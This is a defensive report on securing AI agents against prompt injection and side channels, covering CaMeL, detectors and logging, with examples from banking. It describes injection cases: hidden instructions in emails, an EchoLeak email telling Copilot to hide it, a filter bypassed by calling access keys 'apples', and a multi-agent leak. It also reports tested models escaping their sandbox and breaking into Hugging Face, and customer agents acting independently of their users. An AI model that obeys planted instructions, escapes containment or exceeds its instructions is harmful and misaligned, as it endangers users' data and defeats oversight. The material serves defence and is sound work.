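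None of these figures measures how often a model gives biased answers. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, 39 of 41 scenarios required the model to take a harmful action, such as sending data or changing a file, and the other two depended only on the text of its answer. A lender that uses a model to summarise applications would have to measure the risk of biased answers itself, for example by planting passages in old files and comparing the assessments with and without them.

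## Limiting what a model can read and do

Even the models that do best in published tests sometimes follow instructions planted in outside content. An organisation can prepare by assuming that an attack will eventually succeed and limiting what the model can access.

### Treating the model as untrusted

An operating system gives each program its own memory and checks every request to open a file, so a hostile program can do only limited damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the software around an agent should treat the model the same way. The model proposes an action, and ordinary code outside the model decides whether to carry it out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email, and argues that the system should stay secure whatever that user does.

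*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a test that assumes an attacker controls every word the model writes. The agent should still be unable to exceed the authority it received or use a stolen credential on another machine, and its actions should leave a record that shows who was responsible.

A limit in ordinary code works the same way however an attacker words an email. If an assistant has no payment tool, no email can cause it to make a payment. A filter that looks for hostile text is less reliable, because the attacker can keep rewording the email. Willison notes that vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

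### The three-part test and the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's three-part test, the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

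The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that deletes a file or raises a credit limit without sending data anywhere.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. Removing any one property stops the theft, but each choice still leaves some risk.

| Property removed | How | What the attacker can no longer do | What can still go wrong |
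|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The assistant reads email only from trusted senders | Reach the model by sending spam | An attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The assistant runs in a test environment without real email | Steal real messages | The assistant cannot manage a real inbox |
| Changes and outside communication | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Have the inbox forwarded | The assistant may still give the user a misleading summary |

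Meta says that an agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. An agent can also change which of the properties it has during a session. For example, it could research a supplier on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Text from the web would remain in its context and could still bias its answer, but the agent could not send the files out.

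Meta also describes a travel assistant that visits only web addresses from trusted sources and never visits ones it has made up. This works only if the developer defines "trusted sources" narrowly. Claude's page-fetching tool had a similar rule, and an attacker got around it by putting the addresses on a web page.

Meta's Rule of Two excludes some harms, such as a biased assessment of a loan applicant or other misinformation in an agent's answer. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires.

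### Controls and the actions they block

Least privilege blocks any action for which the agent has no tool or permission. An assistant that summarises a customer's transactions needs to read that customer's records, but not to make transfers or view other customers' accounts.

A credential that expires after ten minutes and works on only one machine is much less useful to a thief than a long-lived "bearer" credential, which works for anyone who holds it. *Delegation Without Trust* criticises agent frameworks for giving tools long-lived bearer credentials. A manipulated agent can still misuse a short-lived credential before it expires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised. The system also has to check on whose behalf the agent is acting.

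Checking the user's own access rights matters most when the agent looks up documents. If the agent searches with its own account, which has wide access, a junior employee could use it to read board papers. Applying the employee's access rights at retrieval keeps those papers out of the prompt. The check has to come before the model sees the text, because a model that has read a secret may reveal it. It gives little protection when an attacker targets someone who already has wide access.

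Read-only tools prevent an agent from changing records or sending messages. They do not necessarily stop data from leaving, because an agent that fetches a web page can put data into the address it requests. A tool that reads only from an internal database is therefore safer than one that reads from the internet.

Lists of permitted destinations block messages to unknown recipients and payments to unknown accounts. They work best when they name a specific recipient rather than a whole domain. Several of the attacks on commercial assistants sent data through an approved domain where the attacker also had an account.

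Isolated execution runs the agent's code or browser in a restricted environment, often called a sandbox. It can stop an injected command from reading the passwords stored on a programmer's computer. Meta suggests running a research agent's browser without saved logins. However, a sandbox does not prevent misuse of the functions it allows. Tallam and Miller point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can still make it send confidential data in a plausible message.

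A system can require human approval before a consequential action, such as a payment. The approver needs to see the actual recipient and amount, because a manipulated model could describe the payment misleadingly. The approval also has to go directly from the person to the software that enforces it. *AGATE* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls, ignores a model's claim that someone has approved an action.

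### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Most of these controls apply to a whole tool or account. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, also restricts actions according to where each piece of data came from. It builds on the design from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed CaMeL after seeing little progress for two and a half years.

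Suppose an employee asks an assistant to pay the invoice in the latest email from a supplier called Acme. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

1. **Planning.** The planning model sees the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Acme")
invoice = extract(email, ["account", "amount"])
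send_money(recipient=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

2. **Reading.** Only now does an interpreter, the software that runs the program, open the email. It passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values. If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model cannot carry it out. The most it can do is return a false account number or amount.

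3. **Labelling.** The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording its sources and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels. The account number and amount therefore carry a label showing that they came from an email.

4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function written by the developer. The policy receives the name of the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a suitable rule for payments:

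allow send_money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source.

Under this rule, the interpreter refuses the payment to Acme. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can ask the user to confirm a risky action instead of blocking it.

The first two steps stop an attacker from adding actions to the plan, and the last two stop them from misusing the actions already in it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that the plan for the task would never contain. In the other 47, the plan could include everything the attacker needed, so security depended on the labels and policies.

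Outside data can still affect which parts of a plan run. If the program pays overdue invoices today and schedules the others for later, an attacker can use a false due date to make it pay an invoice early. The attacker can choose between these two branches but cannot add a third.

### Task completion and cost

The main test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, with planted attacks. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. Later tests with the policies on gave less favourable results.

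| Test | Model | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 banking tasks, three runs each (Garby and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| 16 banking tasks, three runs each (Garby and colleagues) | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| All 97 tasks (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | 50.5% |

None of these runs contained an attack. The banking results have wide margins of error, about 27 percentage points either way with policies on, but the third test points in the same direction. That test, however, used a small model whose plans often failed for other reasons. CaMeL and its extension CaMeLoT each blocked 17 of the 97 legitimate tasks.

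The policies improved security only slightly in Garby and colleagues' tests, because the fixed plan had already stopped almost every attack. Across the two models, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without the policies, and none of 588 succeeded with them. A bank might still accept the loss of usefulness for payments, where a single successful attack can be expensive, but not for sorting email.

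CaMeL can also reduce task completion when no policies are in force. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks without policies, and CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Most failures occurred because the planner had to settle on a plan before seeing any data. If Acme's email contained a link to the invoice instead of the invoice itself, an ordinary agent could open the link, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if the plan had allowed for it.

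The second model adds delay and expense. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds, based on one to two seconds per request to GPT-4. They did not measure this on CaMeL. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary software where the data have a fixed format.

### Extensions and criticisms

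CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent read the database, and the second put the resulting summary into its request to the third. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, including the untrusted text from the database. It added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

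Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The second agent's planner receives the instruction "send the summary to Julie" but not the summary itself. The researchers tested 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks may have been too easy to show how well the defence would withstand a determined attacker, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The extension lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

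Garby and colleagues found errors in the way CaMeL tracks data. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it to "not rich" only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret. The program can then reveal that the customer is rich. CaMeL also retries failed attempts. An attacker can learn one bit of a secret from whether a policy blocked an attempt, and can learn the rest from repeated attempts.

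The researchers' own agent, Randori, runs on software with a machine-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps. With its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate. The comparison favours Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Randori's planner can also "endorse" untrusted data, marking it as trusted. Using MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 64.6% of tasks with endorsement and 54.2% without it.

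Endorsement is fairly safe when the data can take only a few values. If an assistant sorts emails into four categories, an attacker can influence at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An eight-digit account number carries about 26.6 bits, and endorsing one lets the attacker choose any account.

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about order, such as "a manager must approve a payment before the assistant makes it". CaMeLoT addresses this by turning the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and checking the rules against each path before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planner, which can repair the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in this form. The other six depended at least partly on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file.

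### A supplier's email with a changed account number

Suppose a criminal wants Acme's payment to go to another account. They could hide an instruction in the email telling the model to use a different account number, or they could openly write that Acme has changed banks and give their own account as the new one. The second version contains no instruction to the model, and it might fool an employee as easily as an assistant.

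| Control | Does it stop a payment to the false account? |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only if the assistant may prepare payments but not release them, and someone then notices the false number |
| Short-lived credentials | No, because the assistant pays while its credential is valid |
| The employee's own access rights | No, if the employee is entitled to pay suppliers |
| Read-only tools | The assistant cannot pay, but the employee may copy the false number from its summary |
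| A list of approved accounts | Yes, unless someone adds the false account because of the email |
| Isolated execution | No, because the payment uses a permitted tool |
| Human approval | Only if the approver compares the number with a separate record |
| CaMeL's fixed plan alone | No, because the plan stays the same and only the number changes |
| CaMeL's labels and payment rule | Yes, but they would also block the correct number if it came from the email |

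A better plan would let the assistant pay Acme without using any number from the email. It would take the account number from the company's supplier record and the amount from its purchase order. The employee would give the order number in the request. If the assistant took the order number from the email instead, the amount it looked up would inherit the email's label and the interpreter would block the payment.

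When a supplier changes banks, someone has to confirm the new details, for example by calling a telephone number the company already holds. The assistant that reads email should not be able to edit supplier records. If a false account number is already in a record, CaMeL will treat it as trusted and send the payment to that account.

Randori's only two failures in 1,296 attacked runs involved a similar case. The user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori blocked the attack when it could not endorse data, but it would then have refused a legitimate file too. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers place this case outside the threats it is meant to stop. Labels show where an instruction came from, but they cannot show whether a document the user told the agent to obey is legitimate.

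### Objections and replies

Strict limits make agents less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this trade-off. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in order to make them more secure. This is easier to accept for a company's invoice-paying assistant, which doesn't need to book flights, than for a general-purpose personal assistant.

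Better models may recover some of the lost usefulness. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the two strongest models' scores by 13.4 points, compared with the average of 21.6. But even a better planner cannot complete a task if the policy blocks the data flow it needs. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, the two models each completed 18 of 48 banking runs with policies on.

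Approval has a similar problem, because people who see too many warnings start to accept them without reading. Meta lists this as a way its own rule can fail. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk. The agent could read low-risk data after a basic check, but would need quick confirmation to change the user's own files using untrusted data, and stronger approval for irreversible actions such as payments. This reduces the number of requests, though an approver who can rely only on the supplier's email can still approve a false account.

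Some products now rely more on automatic checks. Willison reports that Anthropic has made auto mode the default in its programming tool Claude Code for several subscription types. An automatic check does not get tired, but it can make mistakes and does not set a fixed limit on what the agent can do.

Policies are also hard to write because an agent can combine its tools in any order, as *Agent-Sentry* (2026) explains. Ten tools allow 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences of five calls. Tallam and Miller add that a large company may have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy, and that the rules can become inconsistent. They recommend keeping shared rules in one place and writing them in a language designed for access control.

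Nikolaou and colleagues use a language model to help turn a user's request into rules. The model can choose only from fixed forms, such as "A must happen before B". Ordinary software then writes the rules and rejects any that refer to nonexistent tools. This prevents malformed rules, but someone still has to check that the rules express what the company wants.

### Leaks that permissions do not stop

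Permissions do not stop a network observer from measuring packets or another customer from timing a shared cache. An organisation that limits its agents still needs defences against those leaks, such as padding and separate caches.

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inherently block side channels either. A program might fetch a harmless web page once for every overdue invoice. Each request could pass the policy check, but the website's owner could learn how many invoices are overdue by counting the requests. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops or combining the requests into one. A combined request hides the number of invoices from anyone who only counts requests, but if it grows longer with each invoice, its size can still reveal the number.

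## Monitoring for attacks

Permissions limit the damage an attack can do, but an organisation also needs to know when someone has attacked it. Its own records may contain all the evidence or none, depending on the attack.

### What each attack leaves behind

| Attacker | Trace | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recording encrypted packets | None | Nowhere in the victim's systems |
| Another tenant probing a shared cache | Many requests with the same opening and different endings | The provider's request log |
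| A program on the same machine | Unusual cache activity, and sometimes requests to the model | Performance counters and the local model's request log |
| The author of outside content | The injected text and whatever the model did after reading it | The agent's log |

A bank cannot detect a network observer, but it can measure how much its own traffic would reveal.

Cache probing is easier to spot because it takes many guesses. *Mirage* stores a fingerprint of whatever follows a sensitive opening and counts how many different fingerprints each user produces. Exact repeats do not add to the count, so the defence does not mistake an app that retries a failed request for an attacker. Tracking 10,000 openings takes about 35 megabytes of ordinary memory and about 6 microseconds per check. Only the provider sees all the tenants' requests, so a bank that rents a model has to ask its supplier to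 watch for this. An attacker who already holds a complete guess, such as a leaked draft, may need only one burst of requests, which can look like a busy customer's traffic.

Attacks through the processor cache can show up in performance counters, which count events inside the chip such as failed cache lookups. An attacker who keeps filling or clearing the cache causes many failed lookups. Carnà, Ferracci and colleagues (2024) built a monitor into the operating system that reads the counters for every program, and reported that it caught a large family of cache attacks. Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reproduced results of this kind, but then hid an attack inside a modified harmless program, where it caused no statistically significant change in the counters. They concluded that such detection is not ready for real-world use.

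The attacker in *Detokenization Leaks* may also leave a trace in the request log while learning which measurements go with which tokens. In the quick method, the attacker asks the model to repeat sequences of ten tokens, five times each, which would stand out. The slow method uses ordinary questions, which would stand out only by their number.

Injected content leaves the best evidence of an attack, if the organisation keeps a copy of what the model read. Recording only the web address is not enough, because a page can change or differ between visitors. In one attack, a page for a fictional coffee shop was used to extract a user's details from Claude, while other visitors saw a different version.

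### What to record

To reconstruct an injection, an investigator needs to know what the model read and what it did next. A useful log therefore contains:

- each source the agent retrieved, with the text in the form the model received it
- each tool call, with its arguments, result and time
- the destination of any message, payment, upload or web request
- an identifier for the credential the agent used, and the person it was acting for
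- each approval, including who gave it and what the approval screen showed
- the model's version, its standing instructions and its answer

The last item matters because investigators often cannot recreate an answer by running the model again. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a risk catalogue by members of a financial-technology foundation, notes that providers may change a model without telling customers, and that even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input.

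To detect cache probes, the provider needs different records: the account, time and length of each request, a fingerprint of its opening text, the number of cached tokens it used, and the rate of requests.

Ordinary software outside the model should write these records. The email in the EchoLeak attack told Copilot not to mention it, and a model that kept its own log could follow a similar instruction and leave the email out. The program that carries out tool calls can write an entry before each call and send it to a separate system, where the agent's credentials don't let it change or delete anything. The log can include the model's explanation of its actions, but reviewers should treat it as a claim to check.

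The logging system can make tampering visible by chaining its entries:

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, entry j),

where H is a hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so someone has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

A complete log contains customers' questions, account details and internal documents, which makes it a target too. The organisation can keep the full text for a short time under strict access rules and keep less revealing details, such as times and destinations, for longer, subject to what its supervisors require. It should never log passwords or access keys. Replacing a name with a plain hash gives little protection, because anyone with a list of customers can hash every name and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Analysts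 who use a language model to summarise the log need to limit that model's permissions, because the log contains the injected instructions.

### Kinds of detector

**Classifiers on incoming content** read each email, page or tool result before the agent does and estimate whether it contains an injection. Most are small language models trained for this purpose, but a general model with a suitable prompt can also be used. Using the same model as detector and agent can still help. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in both roles. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection at least partly, the same model flagged the page as an attack in a separate test.

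**Checks on outgoing data** look for sensitive data such as account numbers or access keys. They are most useful when they examine the data itself rather than the agent's description of it. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s* (2025) describes a test in which the programming assistant Cursor refused to search for access keys. The tester then asked for "apples", which she defined as any text starting with the same characters as a common type of access token, and Cursor complied. A check for those characters in outgoing messages would catch the tokens whatever they were called, but not if the agent encoded them or sent them one letter at a time.

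**Rules on tool calls** check an agent's actions before it takes them. In a conference talk covered by SC Media, Zenity's Tamir Ishay Sharbat said that agents often have filters on input and output but "no filter between the LLM and its tools". His team had got a customer-service agent to email them records from a customer database. A rule that holds any message containing such records would apply however the attacker worded the request.

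**Comparison with normal behaviour** raises an alarm when an agent or customer does something unusual, such as opening 500 customer files in a session that normally needs three. *Mirage* applies this to semantic caches, where ordinary users rephrase one question while attackers move from topic to topic. Rephrasings of a topic had an average similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.45 for an attacker's probes. This kind of detector can find new attacks, but it also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new product or the end of the tax year.

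### How often detectors are wrong

Most published error rates are for classifiers that screen incoming content. Liu (2026) tested 15 of these classifiers on what an agent's tools return in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without any model or attacker involved, so every alarm on those results was false. The table shows six of the classifiers. The first two columns of figures use each classifier's normal setting. The others show how many attacks it caught when adjusted to flag 1% of harmless items.

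| Detector | Harmless results flagged (AgentDojo) | Harmless tasks blocked (AgentDojo) | Attacks caught (AgentDojo) | Attacks caught (τ-bench) | Attacks caught (BIPIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
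| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

One false alarm can stop a whole task, and an average AgentDojo task involved 3.5 tool results. If a detector flags 30.1% of harmless results independently, it blocks about

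1 − (1 − 0.301)³·⁵ ≈ 71%

of harmless tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. In one banking task, the user wanted to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score, which would have stopped the task.

A detector's success on one test was a poor predictor of its success on another. Liu attributes PIGuard's high BIPIA score to its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. Mozilla.ai had compared nine detectors in 2025 and concluded from the BIPIA results that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. As far as Liu could tell, Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the attacks in these tests, but it did include documents and tool results with planted instructions. False alarms were more consistent across tests. A detector that raised many on AgentDojo usually raised many on τ-bench too.

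Results also depend on the setting and the prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts, while Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks and flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. A general language model used as the detector caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four prompts it received. With the prompt that had the highest detection rate, it also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts.

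Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, tested prompt-injection detectors on web pages. Most of the injections came from real websites that Perplexity's browser agent had visited. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score among the general models but flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages, depending on the page's format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.8% to 4.8% and had a lower overall score. A small detector they trained had a higher overall score than either and flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages, though it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. Screening a million pages would cost about $180 with the small detector, compared with $19,000 to $181,000 with the frontier models.

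Detectors do much worse against attackers who can revise their text after each failure, and screening tends to slow such attackers down without stopping them.

### A million documents a day

Suppose a company's agents read a million documents a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, a lower false-alarm rate than most of the tests above found. On an average day it raises

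- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Fewer than 1% of the alarms point to a real attack because attacks are rare, which is also why a rare topic is hard to find in encrypted traffic. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes 84 hours a day, or a full working day for ten or eleven people.

The company could instead alert its staff only when the agent reads a flagged document and then attempts a risky action, such as paying a new account or writing to a new recipient. Suppose the agent attempts such an action after 2% of harmless documents and follows the instructions in four of the ten malicious ones.

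| When staff receive an alarm | False alarms | True alarms | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags a document | 1,000 | 9.5 | 84 hours |
| A risky action follows any document | 20,000 | 4 | 1,667 hours |
| Both | 20 | 3.8 | 2 hours |

One person could handle the combined alarms in a morning. Most of the true alarms that the combination drops concern documents the model ignored, and the company can search those documents later for signs of a campaign. The combination misses biased summaries, because writing a summary isn't a risky action. It also misses attacks that get past the classifier, so the most dangerous actions need a limit or approval even when the classifier has flagged nothing.

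The saving depends on the two signals being fairly independent. A harmless invoice may trigger both, because it contains instructions and normally leads to a payment. If agents attempted a risky action after 20% of the harmless documents that the detector flagged, staff would receive about 200 false alarms and need 17 hours to review them.

Perplexity's data suggest that most alarms are false in practice. Over about a year, a classifier and a set of keyword searches flagged pages as suspicious, and 1.09 million remained after Chen and colleagues removed duplicates. Three language models voted on each page and accepted only 5.3% as real injections. Even if the classifier had found all of these, at most about one in nine of the distinct pages it flagged would have contained an injection.

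### Responding to an alarm

An automatic response can hold the suspicious action while the agent's other work continues, so a false alarm disrupts less work. If a person confirms the attack, the usual order is to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and then trace the damage. The credentials have to be revoked because a stolen access key keeps working on the attacker's machine after the agent stops. The organisation also has to replace any keys or passwords that appeared in text the agent read.

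To trace an attack, investigators start with the malicious document and search the log for every session that retrieved it. They list what each session wrote afterwards, including messages, files, database changes and saved memories. They then search for sessions that read any of those, and repeat the process until they find nothing new. At the 2025 conference that SC Media covered, Nvidia's Rich Harang stated the principle as "Once tainted, always untrusted". Restarting the agent without clearing its saved memories could start the attack again.

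If a provider detects a cache probe, it can suspend the attacker's account, give each tenant a separate cache and work out whose text was in the shared cache at the time. After a network leak, however, the organisation can only protect future traffic, because it cannot recall packets that someone has already recorded.

### Testing for attacks and leaks

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Sharbat's advice to companies with public-facing agents was "Go hack yourself before anyone else does". To test monitoring, the team can plant harmless instructions in test emails and documents, then record whether the model followed them, whether an alarm reached someone, how long that person took to stop the agent, and whether the log showed everything the planted text had reached.

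The organisation can measure false alarms by applying Liu's method to results from its own tools, but it needs a large sample. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo results, yet by the usual rule for zero events, its true rate could still be as high as 0.9%. Showing that a detector's rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmless results without a false alarm.

Red teams rarely find side channels by writing hostile emails, so leaks need tests of their own. A bank could check its chatbot's traffic in three steps:

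1. Hold several hundred test conversations on two subjects and record the encrypted packets on the customer's side.
2. Compare the packet sizes with the lengths of the tokens in the answers. If they rise and fall together, an eavesdropper can see token lengths.
3. Train a classifier on most of the conversations and test it on 200 others, half on each subject. Guessing would get about 100 right, and more than 114 would be unlikely by chance.

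A score near 100 shows only that this classifier found nothing, and a better one might succeed. The bank should repeat the test on the connection to its model supplier.

The supplier may treat all the bank's customers as a single user, which could let them share a cache. The bank can test for this by running Gu and colleagues' timing audit between two customer logins in its own app. It needs to repeat both tests whenever it or its supplier changes the model or the serving software, because an update that speeds up answers can open a new leak.

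## What banks and their supervisors do

An attack on a language model could expose several kinds of information that banks hold, most obviously customer data such as names, balances and payment histories. An instruction planted in an email can make an assistant send these records out directly. A side channel usually reveals less, for example that someone has asked about insolvency.

A bank may also need to hide the subject of an inquiry. Microsoft used the legality of money laundering as the test topic for its Whisper Leak attack. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity, because they might move the money. An eavesdropper on a compliance officer's home Wi-Fi who repeatedly detected questions about money laundering could guess that the bank was investigating someone, but not whom.

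Market-sensitive work is at risk too. Bankers preparing a merger may put draft announcements into their prompts. Another tenant with a leaked draft could check a shared cache for it, and might make money from knowing that the deal was still active.

A side channel cannot move money by itself. A bank can lose control over payments if outside content manipulates an assistant that has a payment tool, or if an agent exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved.

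### Controls on banks' own agents

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 2026) reported that some US banks were restricting the agents they run themselves. The changes followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face and other organisations. The version of the story in Hindustan Times gives the number of unnamed sources for each change.

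| Reported change | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems, and getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | Four |
| Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent, and studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
| Keeping passwords, activity records and security controls out of agents' reach | Three |
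| Managing agents through the same identity and access systems as other users | Two |
| Restricting agents' credentials, and keeping test environments apart from daily operations | Two |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Recording which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it | One |
| Testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

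The figures are numbers of people, not banks, and it is unclear from the story which bank has adopted which control. Banks had not finished some of the changes and were still reviewing kill switches and studying how to detect borrowed credentials. Other changes extend safeguards that banks already had. The sources said no bank had suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

Limits on access and credentials reduce the damage whether an agent goes wrong by itself or follows an instruction injected through an email. A limit on running time helps more against an agent that spends hours looking for weaknesses than against an injected instruction, which may need only one answer to work, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

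A kill switch has to stop more than the agent's main program, because any other processes the agent has started, such as a nightly scheduled job, can continue after the agent stops. Banks are therefore looking for ways to identify everything an agent has created.

The bank also needs someone to take over the work when an agent is shut down. Suppose the agent clears 2,000 fraud alerts a day, and the bank has ten trained reviewers who can each clear 60 a day. After a two-day shutdown, 2,800 alerts would still be waiting. The bank would have to decide in advance which alerts its reviewers should check first, or keep an older fraud system running as a backup.

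Naresh Raheja, a risk consultant who used to work for a US banking regulator, is the only expert the story names on these controls. He said banks were putting more emphasis on monitoring after deployment because agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal. Another source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. This agrees with research on prompt injection, where the more dependable limits are enforced by ordinary code outside the model.

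None of the changes in the table targets packet sizes or shared caches. The Hugging Face incident that prompted the banks' concern involved agents taking actions, not an outsider measuring their traffic, which may explain the omission.

### Agents that customers bring

Banks have less control over agents that belong to someone else. *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), found in October that major US banks were detecting unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password. This broke the banks' rules even though the customer had agreed to it, because banks generally require customers to log in themselves. Some agents also contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

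These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and the reports do not show how common the problem is. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money. It also cites a banking source who cautioned against automatically calling such access unauthorised when the customer has chosen to share the login.

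IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* and Business Today describe how individual institutions have responded.

| Institution | Reported position on outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that use customers' credentials, and is updating its terms of service |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to customer accounts |
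| Wells Fargo | Is updating its terms to restrict automated access and clarify liability |
| Citigroup | Does not let agents log in or make transactions, but allows read-only access through approved data providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, and is developing read-only connections |

A bank cannot easily tell an agent from a customer because a password proves only that whoever entered it knows it. If the agent works through the customer's browser, the bank may also see the customer's usual device and internet address. The customer can also give the agent a one-time code. The bank can look for signs of automation, such as a form filled in faster than anyone can type, but an agent can slow down. Some customers with disabilities may also show these signs because they use software to fill in forms.

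The source in Gulf News said that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' credentials, but an executive told Mills that their bank struggled to tell one agent from another, or an agent with the customer's permission from one that had gone rogue. Both accounts could be true, since it is easier to detect that software is using an account than to find out whose instructions it is following. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, a count that leaves out any agent Schwab failed to recognise.

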